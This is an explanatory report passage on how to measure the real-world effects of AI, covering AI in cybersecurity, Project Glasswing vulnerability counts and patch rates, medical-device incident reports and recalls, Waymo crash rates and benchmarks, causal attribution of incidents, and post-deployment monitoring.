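Verizon's figures on consequences are mixed. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment, featured in 48% of breaches, up from 44%. But 69% of victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to about $140,000. Lower payments reduce criminals' income, but a victim that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of business. Verizon also examined more breaches than ever before, and it leaves readers to decide whether that is good or bad. The count depends on how many cases its nearly 100 contributors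 share, and it has no denominator, so it does not give a breach rate.

Attackers also use AI, which complicates all of these trends. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. Attackers can use it to find flaws and write convincing messages faster, while defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install fixes without breaking anything. The report also finds no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems attack or defend networks, or to track how these abilities change.

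A company's breaches can rise even when its defensive AI works, because attackers can use AI too. Suppose a company has eight breaches in the year before it installs AI and ten in the year after. If attackers' use of AI would otherwise have raised the number to 14, the defensive AI prevented four breaches, although a before-and-after comparison shows an increase of two. Only a comparison with similar companies that faced the same attackers but didn't use defensive AI could reveal the benefit.

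### Trials and simulated attacks

The simplest way for a security team to make a fair comparison is to randomly assign each alert to an analyst with or without AI, then compare how long the analysts took and how often they were right. A few hundred alerts might be enough. But speed and accuracy are process measures, and the Penda trial found that decisions can be rated better without measurably improving outcomes. Handling alerts faster also will not reduce losses if the dangerous intrusions never trigger an alert.

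Simulated attacks solve that problem, because the testers know about every attack, including those that the defenders missed. Researchers could run the same kinds of attack against a network with AI detection switched on or off at random. By the sample-size formula used for the medical trials, a test of whether AI raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% would need:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.20² ≈ 80 attacks per group

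Companies already run tests like these, though usually for other purposes. Verizon reports that in simulated phishing campaigns, the median share of people who fell for calls and text messages was 40% higher than for emails, though only 35 of the campaigns did not use email. Cobalt, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, found that serious weaknesses fell from 20% to 11% of its findings. These results measure people's mistakes and software weaknesses rather than losses, and neither compares companies with and without AI. Real criminals also choose their targets and change their methods when an attack fails, so a system that stops 80% of simulated attacks may stop a smaller share of real ones.

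### Claims per insured firm

Insurers are in a better position to measure losses, because they know how many firms they cover as well as how many make a claim. That gives them the denominator that IBM's study lacks:

loss per insured firm = claims per firm × average loss per claim

The available figures don't yet use this advantage. Verizon's Breach Impact Study (2026) analysed about 70,000 cyber insurance claims and reports that insurable losses rose from roughly $60,000 to around $100,000 in claims made between 2019 and 2024. The study measures losses rather than speed, but it doesn't show what share of insured firms made a claim, or whether firms with AI made fewer claims. Its amounts are also about a fiftieth of IBM's average. IBM leaves out very small breaches and includes estimates of lost business, so the two figures cover different events and costs.

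An insurer could run a much more informative study by offering an AI detection system to a random selection of its clients and comparing claims from all clients, including those that never had a breach. Suppose that 10% of firms have a breach each year and AI reduces this to 8%:

n = 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 firms per group

If only half of the firms that receive the offer install the system, the rate in that group falls to 9% instead of 8%, and the study needs about 13,500 firms per group. The insurer should still count the firms that declined in that group, because those that accept may have the best security staff. Introducing the system in stages, in random order, would let every client benefit eventually.

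Insurance claims would not include breaches that nobody discovered or losses too small to be worth claiming. AI might also uncover breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would raise the number of claims from firms that use it. The insurer could limit this problem by counting only breaches that are hard to overlook, such as those that stop a firm from operating.

The study would also need to test whether attackers moved to firms without the AI. The insurer could offer the system to most of its clients in some industries and to only a few in others, choosing the industries at random. If attackers do move, firms without the AI should have more breaches in industries where most of their competitors have it than in the others.

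## Counts of software vulnerabilities found and fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit, for example to steal data or take over a computer. A company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities can count the ones it finds, but nobody can count the breaches that a security system prevented. Finding a vulnerability protects people only if someone repairs it, users install the repair, and an attacker would otherwise have exploited it.

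The main public source of such counts is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Its partners, at first about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, use Anthropic's Claude Mythos models to search their own code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

### From a suspected flaw to an avoided attack

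An open-source flaw normally goes through six stages:

1. The model reports a suspected flaw.
2. An outside security firm reproduces the fault and confirms that it is real.
3. The program's maintainers receive a private report.
4. The maintainers release a patch, which is a repaired version of the code.
5. Users install the patch.
6. An attacker who would have exploited the flaw no longer can.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the May figures for the first two stages, and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives those for the next two. For August, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) analyses the public record for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that month's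 reviews. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | Late August | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (most serious only) | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,587 (most serious only) | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No data | No data | No data |
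| Attack avoided | No data | No data | No data |

By November, reviewers had examined only 17% of the suspected flaws, giving priority to those that looked most serious, and had confirmed 94.2% of the ones they examined. The rest may be less reliable. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review.

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month both before and after late August, but the share of reported flaws with a patch fell from about 18% to 12% because the number of reports more than doubled. The steady pace suggests that maintainers had little spare capacity. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 unpatched flaws, if all of them need a patch.

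VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes by November, 15 of them since September. These numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, which lists each flaw with a status such as "disclosed" or "fixed". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the dashboard's count of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That count has risen by 208 since late August. The ledger may lag because a flaw's details appear there only after a waiting period.

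### Partners' flaws are a separate count

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning added 5,500 by October.

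The partners' total comes from a survey that only some of them answered. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic expects the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That estimate could be too high if the partners that found the most flaws were the most likely to answer. Even a complete survey would count flaws rather than measure their impact.

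Anthropic has not published how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws now have patches. The 97 open-source patches were for flaws outside that group, so dividing 97 by 10,000 gives a meaningless figure of about 1%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) could lead readers to make this mistake because it describes the 1,596 open-source reports as part of the 10,000.

Organisations that search their own code can fix it much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla has staff who know the code and can release updates themselves, whereas Anthropic has to persuade others to act on its open-source reports. Anthropic chose Mozilla as an example, so other organisations may have fixed a smaller share of their flaws. In October,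 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### The dispute over missing patches

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier welcomed the discovery of the flaws but found it "weird" that almost none of them had a patch. His main objection was that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

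Anthropic has a good reason for some secrecy, since the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. For each flaw, the ledger lists a code computed from a full description, and any change to the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, outsiders can check that nobody has altered it. But outsiders cannot tell from the code whether an unpublished flaw is real or serious, and the partners' flaws have no public ledger.

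Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably released patches without announcing them, so Anthropic had missed those. Its reports were also adding to the work of people who already had too much to do.

Later figures show that the first reason explains only part of the shortfall. The 90 days for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 ended in August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some may not need one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its early reports without vetting them.

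### The expected benefit of finding a flaw

The benefit of finding a flaw depends on how much the discovery lowers the chance of an attack:

expected benefit = sum over all flaws of (p₀ − p₁) × D

Here p₀ is the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw if the AI had not found it, p₁ is the chance that they will exploit it now that the AI has, and D is the damage they would do. In this invented example, maintainers have patched all three flaws:

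| Invented example | Severity rating | p₀ | p₁ | D | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that attackers can rarely reach | Critical | 0.1% | 0% | $50 million | $50,000 |
| A widely used login page | Medium | 10% | 2% | $5 million | $400,000 |
| Devices whose owners rarely update them | High | 2% | 5% | $5 million | −$150,000 |

The total benefit is $300,000, and most of it comes from fixing the lowest-rated flaw. The third discovery does harm because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, and most owners never install the patch.

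Records of attacks give some evidence about p₁. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But the figure would also be low if the programme had succeeded and users had installed the patches before attackers could exploit the flaws. The count also leaves out undetected and future attacks.

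The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. It can help estimate p₁ for flaws too new to have a record. Neither EPSS nor the attack records can supply p₀, because both cover flaws that are already public, while p₀ concerns what would have happened if the AI had never found the flaw.

How often other people find the same flaws could provide evidence about p₀. Garrity identified 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed another flaw, in the encryption software OpenSSL, well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's discovery added little or nothing in such cases.

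VulnCheck also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as flaws that other people found first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had listed twice. Flaws already known to others are among the 419 withdrawn entries, mixed with entries withdrawn for other reasons.

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to p₀. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, which suggests that attackers were unlikely to find it by older methods. But attackers with a model like Mythos might find it in days. Anthropic predicted in May that such models would soon be widely available. If that is right, p₀ is much higher than past attacks suggest.

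The damage, D, depends on how many people use the program and what an attacker could reach through it. Surveys of breach costs give only a rough idea of D because they cover the average breach rather than attacks that exploit a particular flaw.

Severity ratings mostly describe what an attacker could do with a flaw, not how likely an attack is or how many people it would harm. Assessors also disagree about severity. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Of the 1,752 reviewed flaws that the model had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed that rating for 62.4%.

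### Overloaded maintainers and false reports

Each report takes up a maintainer's time, even if the flaw turns out not to exist. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, curl's team spent hours checking five flaws that the model had presented as confirmed and found that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic later sent Stenberg another 45 reports, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 that curl had published by November, VulnCheck counts 19 that were not vulnerabilities, six that were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine that the team had not yet assessed. If each of the 25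 completed assessments took three hours, the team spent 75 hours on them and confirmed six low-severity vulnerabilities.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 94.2% confirmation rate, because the two measure different things. Anthropic's rate covers only flaws that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck links curl's reports to a service described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), which sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. If the reports did come from that service, the 94.2% rate doesn't include them. One project's experience also can't show how often reports to other projects are wrong, particularly because curl's code had already been heavily scrutinized.

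Anthropic introduced an opt-in service that sends unreviewed vulnerability reports to open-source maintainers because its own reviewers could not keep up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Maintainers receive unreviewed reports sooner but must check them themselves. Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

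Too many AI reports can also delay the repair of flaws found by others. If a maintainer spends a week on minor AI reports while a dangerous flaw reported by another researcher waits, the delay raises the chance of an attack. A full calculation would subtract this harm and the maintainers' time from the expected benefit. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News points out.

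### Public flaws and slow updates

Anthropic follows a convention under which the details of a flaw become public 90 days after its discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. The deadline pressures maintainers to act, and users learn from the disclosure that they need to update. Attackers can learn about a flaw in open-source software before the details are published, because anyone can compare the patched code with the old version.

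Many users probably update too slowly to be protected in time, since Verizon reports low repair rates for known exploited flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance says medical devices and industrial control systems may go months or years between updates. When AI finds a flaw, the discovery can therefore help people who update quickly and harm those who can't, even though a dashboard counts the flaw as patched in both cases.

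### What to publish instead of a count of discoveries

Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws. Tracking all the flaws reported in a given month would be more informative. For flaws reported in June, for example, Anthropic could publish what percentage the maintainers accepted, what percentage had a patch within 90 days, and what percentage of users had installed the patch a month later. Flaws reported later would not change these percentages. Partners could publish the same figures for their own software without revealing any individual flaw.

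The queue of unreported flaws could also help to estimate p₀. If 1,000 confirmed flaws stay in the queue for six months and other researchers report 60 of them in that time, those researchers are finding about 1% of the flaws each month. Attackers keep their discoveries secret, so their rate could be higher or lower, but the researchers' rate would still be better evidence than a severity rating.

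Since Anthropic cannot report every flaw at once, it could also choose at random which of several equally urgent flaws to report first. Attacks on flaws reported early could then be compared with attacks on those that had to wait. The difficulty is that attackers exploit so few flaws. By the sample-size formula used for the medical trials, detecting a fall in the share exploited from 0.5% to 0.25% would require:

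n = 7.85 × (0.00498 + 0.00249) / 0.0025² ≈ 9,400 flaws per group

The two groups together would need about three times as many flaws as outside firms had confirmed by November.

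## Incident reports and incident rates

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, such as a missed diagnosis or a driverless car hitting a cyclist, whereas a vulnerability may never hurt anyone. A single report can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had tested for, but not how often it happens or whether the AI made it more likely.

Hospital staff use the WAVE Clinical Platform to watch patients' heart monitors remotely. US regulators received two reports about it up to 2023, both about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a repeat could kill someone. Two reports justify checking how the software sends alerts, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many alerts it sent. Staff without the software might also have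 missed more alarms.

### Who has to report

Those two reports came from the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report certain events, while individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report.

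Two public collections of incidents cover all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, gathers accounts of harm that anyone may submit, most of them news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news from around the world. Nobody has to report to either, so their counts depend on what journalists cover. They will probably include a robotaxi crash in San Francisco but miss a wrongly refused sickness benefit claim in a small town.

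Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows 15 days for most reports and ten for reports of a death. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

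The European Commission originally gave August 2026 as the start date. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment didn't change the Act's general start date, but a duty that falls only on providers of high-risk systems will probably have little practical effect before the new dates.

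### Reports and recalls of medical devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of these reports, 857 were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. Both people who died had used the same blood glucose monitor, and neither report gave any reason to think the monitor was to blame.

That monitor and a system for identifying microbes account for 594 of the reports (63%). They may have more reports because they have more users or more diligent manufacturers, not because they are more dangerous. Some of the monitor's reports described user errors, such as using expired test strips. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the top four product types in their table account for only 82%.

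None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked a date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lacked a date and 13% lacked the reporter's occupation. Location matters particularly for AI, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients.

Another analysis, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths involving only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those studied. The other devices may have worked well, been little used, or had problems that users didn't report.

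A recall is a stronger sign of trouble than a report, because the manufacturer has decided that the device needs correcting or removing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within 458 days of authorization. The most common recorded problems in the recalled devices were with how people used the device (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10).

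Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. Ren and colleagues searched by the names of products and manufacturers, so they may have missed some reports or notices. Still, a regulator relying on these databases would have had little warning of many recalls. Recall counts are also incomplete. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that a similar study left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls.

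Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one (7.8% against 2.6%). After adjustment, devices whose documents lacked information about a study had 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference in risk.

### Failures that nobody reports

Each MAUDE report describes one event, but some AI failures are visible only when predictions are compared with results across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The model is badly wrong, yet no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because each one allows a 20% chance that the patient does not have the disease.

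The forms also have no place to report that a model becomes less accurate as its patient population changes, does worse for one ethnic group, or gives very different answers for two nearly identical patients. Doctors may ignore a tool they find useless, and then there is no malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance, though manufacturers would still have to notice the changes.

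### Three times as many reports from a safer device

In 2021 Acclarent added AI to its TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports about the device in its first three years on the market. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counts at least 100 in the roughly four years since, all unconfirmed. That is about nine times as many per year, which is a good reason to investigate. But if surgeons also used the device nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change.

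Dividing by use is not enough if people's willingness to report has changed as well, as in this invented example:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with the device | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Injuries | 100 | 150 |
| Share of injuries reported | 20% | 40% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per 1,000 operations | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Injuries per 1,000 operations | 1.00 | 0.75 |

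If the number of operations doubles, injuries per operation fall by 25%, and the share of injuries that surgeons report doubles, then reports triple and reports per operation rise by half, even though each operation is safer. News coverage could increase the share reported, because a surgeon who has read about a faulty device is more likely to blame it for the next injury.

### Crashes per million miles

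The best-measured incident rates for any AI system are those for Waymo's driverless taxis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated them in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group. Their study shows how much work it takes to produce a usable rate.

The researchers first needed a definition of a crash that would be the same for human drivers and automated vehicles. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included any physical contact. Human drivers usually tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or at least $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those. The researchers therefore read every company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

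Counting only crashes serious enough to report reversed the comparison between Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. After the researchers removed duplicates and events that were not crashes on public roads, Waymo's cars had 372 crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06 in police records. But the researchers judged only 64 of the crashes serious enough to report, which gives a rate of 1.28, or 68% below the human rate (interval 60% to 75%). That judgement is subjective, although 39 of the 64 were doubtful cases that the researchers counted against Waymo.

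The rate also needs a denominator, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often other companies' cars crash. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. Side-on collisions made up 29% of serious crashes for Cruise, a former competitor, and 17% for Waymo. This may be because Cruise had more side-on collisions per mile, or because it had fewer crashes of other types.

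Waymo's driverless cars had 16 police-reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Their mileage rose faster, from 9.1 million to 40 million, so their crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. With so few crashes, the fall could be due to chance.

The two rates must also count the same unit. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page warns that anyone who compares its crashed vehicles with the lower figure will make its cars look much worse than they are. The same page gives the latest rates, for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

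| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

### Disputes over the human benchmark

According to Gizmodo, critics object that Waymo's staff co-wrote much of the research and that its cars drove almost entirely in cities until late 2025. The second objection is weaker than it seems, because both Waymo and IIHS exclude motorways from their figures for human drivers. IIHS reached a similar result by a different method, though it relied on Waymo's mileage.

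The size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, IIHS estimates that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo raises the police figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Applied to the IIHS figure, this gives:

1.27 / (1 − 0.32) = 1.87

The remaining 3.6-fold gap probably comes mostly from location. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be crowded. Waymo's injury rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the lower benchmark. That lower benchmark probably understates the human injury rate, because it includes quieter places and omits unreported crashes.

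A mistake in the benchmark can reverse a conclusion. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times the for-hire rate. According to City Journal, this figure was based on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

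The researchers retracted the report, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, after Waymo pointed out flaws. Nessen (2026) reports in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that the revised version found 87% fewer serious crashes for Waymo. If the Waymo figure stayed the same, the for-hire fleet must have had about 180 serious crashes instead of 16. The revised version still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with driving in New York.

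People also disagree about which human drivers to use as the benchmark. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that having fewer crashes than average does not make a car "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so we can't calculate their crash rate.

Injury rates also favour Waymo because its cars often drive empty. In nearly half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo car. Exposing fewer people to injury is a real benefit, but empty trips add traffic. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, its injury rate per passenger mile would double from 0.67 to 1.34, still well below 3.77.

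### Denominators for other kinds of work

Miles are a good denominator because each mile gives a driver another chance to crash. Other users of AI need a similar count of chances for harm:

| | Event to count | Denominator | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Emergency admissions for a condition that the clinic missed | Patient visits with the AI switched on, including those where staff ignored it | Visits by similar patients without the AI |
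| Security team | Intrusions that reached customers' data | Computers protected, multiplied by months | Similar networks without the AI |
| Software team | Outages that users noticed | Code changes released | Similar changes written without AI |

The AI should not be able to inflate the denominator of an incident rate. If a security team divided missed intrusions by alerts, a tool could lower the rate by raising more false alarms. A coding tool could likewise inflate the number of code changes, so a software team that measures incidents per change should also track hours of service lost.

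Healthcare, security and software delivery all lack a benchmark as good as police records. A clinic, for example, rarely knows how many diagnoses its staff missed before the AI arrived, and the AI may uncover old mistakes. For a fair comparison, the clinic would need to look for missed conditions in the same way, such as by checking hospital records, for patients seen with and without the tool.

### Judging whether AI caused one incident

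Investigators often start with the "but for" test, a legal rule under which an act or fault caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose an AI system rates a man with chest pain as low risk, a nurse has him wait three hours, and he dies of a heart attack. The AI caused the death in this sense only if the nurse would otherwise have sent him to a doctor sooner and the doctor could have saved him. Investigators can only estimate whether these conditions were met, because both depend on what would have happened without the AI's rating.

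Several things can pass the test. If the ward was also short of staff, and one more doctor would have seen the man in time, then the staffing and the AI's rating were both causes. It's also possible that nothing passes. If an AI system orders a fatal dose of one drug and a nurse separately gives a fatal dose of another, the patient would have died even if only one of them had made a mistake, so neither mistake passes the test. Investigators therefore also ask whether each fault was enough on its own to cause the harm, and list all the contributing causes instead of looking for a single one.

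In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person along the road. Cruise's software probably made the injuries worse, but the pedestrian would not have been there without the human driver. Classifying the crash as either caused by AI or not would leave out one of these two causes.

The judgement is harder when people and machines share the work. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The software detected the victim more than five seconds before the impact but never classified the victim as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision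 of its operators among the contributing causes. People watching a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which an investigation limited to the operator's mistake would have missed.

Babic and colleagues distinguish deaths that occur while a medical device is in use from deaths caused by the device, and both from deaths caused by its AI. In one injury report, a heart scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient, and the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues would like independent investigators to examine serious cases before anyone files the report.

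The answer also depends on what investigators compare the AI with. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Investigators could ask whether an attentive human driving at the same speed would have braked sooner. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers to compare the car with a "careful and competent" driver. Such a driver might have slowed down well before the child appeared, because of the double-parked cars and the crowd of children being dropped off.

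Incident rates can help when the details of a case are unclear. Suppose that two patients per 1,000 suffer an injury without an AI tool and three per 1,000 with it, in otherwise similar groups. If the tool prevents no injuries, the chance that it caused a particular one is:

(3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3

If it also prevents one injury per 1,000, it must cause two of the three, and the chance that it caused a given injury is two-thirds. The rates therefore show only that this chance is at least a third. Many civil courts require a cause to be more likely than not, so a patient might also need evidence about what happened that day to win a case.

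Such evidence depends on records from before the incident. At a minimum, investigators need:

1. the exact input, and the version and settings of the AI that processed it;
2. the output, including which parts of it appeared on the user's screen and when;
3. what the user did next, and what else the user knew at the time;
4. whether other safeguards, such as alarms and second checks, were working.

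Investigators can then run the case again. They can give the same input to the previous version of the software, and ask other nurses, who don't know that the patient died, what they would do with and without the AI's rating. An LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so one replay is not enough. If the dangerous advice appears in three of 100 replays, a single replay would most likely have missed it.

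## Monitoring an AI system after deployment

Investigators can reconstruct an incident only if somebody kept the right records beforehand. Monitoring means keeping these records continuously and checking them regularly, so that an organisation notices when an AI system starts to do harm or stops being useful.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) maps this work. It is report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it draws on three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring:

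| Category | What it checks | Connection to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Indirect, because checking accuracy often requires knowing what happened later |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | None, it watches only the system |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality of its output | Indirect, through process measures |
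| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | None until an attack succeeds |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | None, it watches only the system |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide effects, such as on human flourishing | The closest of the six |

A hospital could do all six kinds of monitoring and still not know whether fewer of its patients had died. Even the last category covers properties of the system rather than what happens to people. This is partly because Rao and colleagues chose to cover only the AI system and the components it interacts with directly. IHI includes outcomes as one of its three areas of monitoring, alongside statistical accuracy and whether clinicians use the tool.

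Workshop participants told NIST that they lacked trusted guidelines, agreed baselines and good data on what the right answer would have been. Some did not know what to do once they had found an anomaly. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The workshops collected opinions, so they show which problems practitioners notice but not how common those problems are.

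### From a log to a decision

Monitoring starts with a log of the AI's advice and what people did with it. The log must include cases in which the AI raised no alert, because these include the missed diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also recommends tracking how often staff override the advice and how long they take to respond. No log captures all use of AI. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that employees may put work questions to an AI service through a personal account, which their employer cannot see.

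Someone then has to link each piece of advice to later events. A patient may be readmitted to a different hospital, and a security team may discover an intruder months after the software cleared the login. Recent cases also look better than older ones because some of their failures have not happened yet. A clinic that counts treatment failures within 30 days should therefore leave out cases less than 30 days old.

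Because outcomes arrive late, organisations also check for drift in the data that goes into the model. They might compare this month's patients or X-ray images with those the developers used to test the model. Such a check can reveal a new scanner or a faulty data feed within days. But drift doesn't always make a model worse, and the check can miss changes that do, as when criminals start using ordinary-looking emails for a new kind of fraud.

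A change in the mix of patients can also make a model appear to be failing. Suppose treatment fails for 1.5% of patients under 80 and 6.5% of older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 10% to 20%, the overall failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, although the model works as well as before for each age group.

Real drift seems to be common. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation and found that none performed stably after deployment. Their calibration (how well predicted risks match actual frequencies) drifted consistently. Four systems from one organisation are too few to show how common drift is elsewhere.

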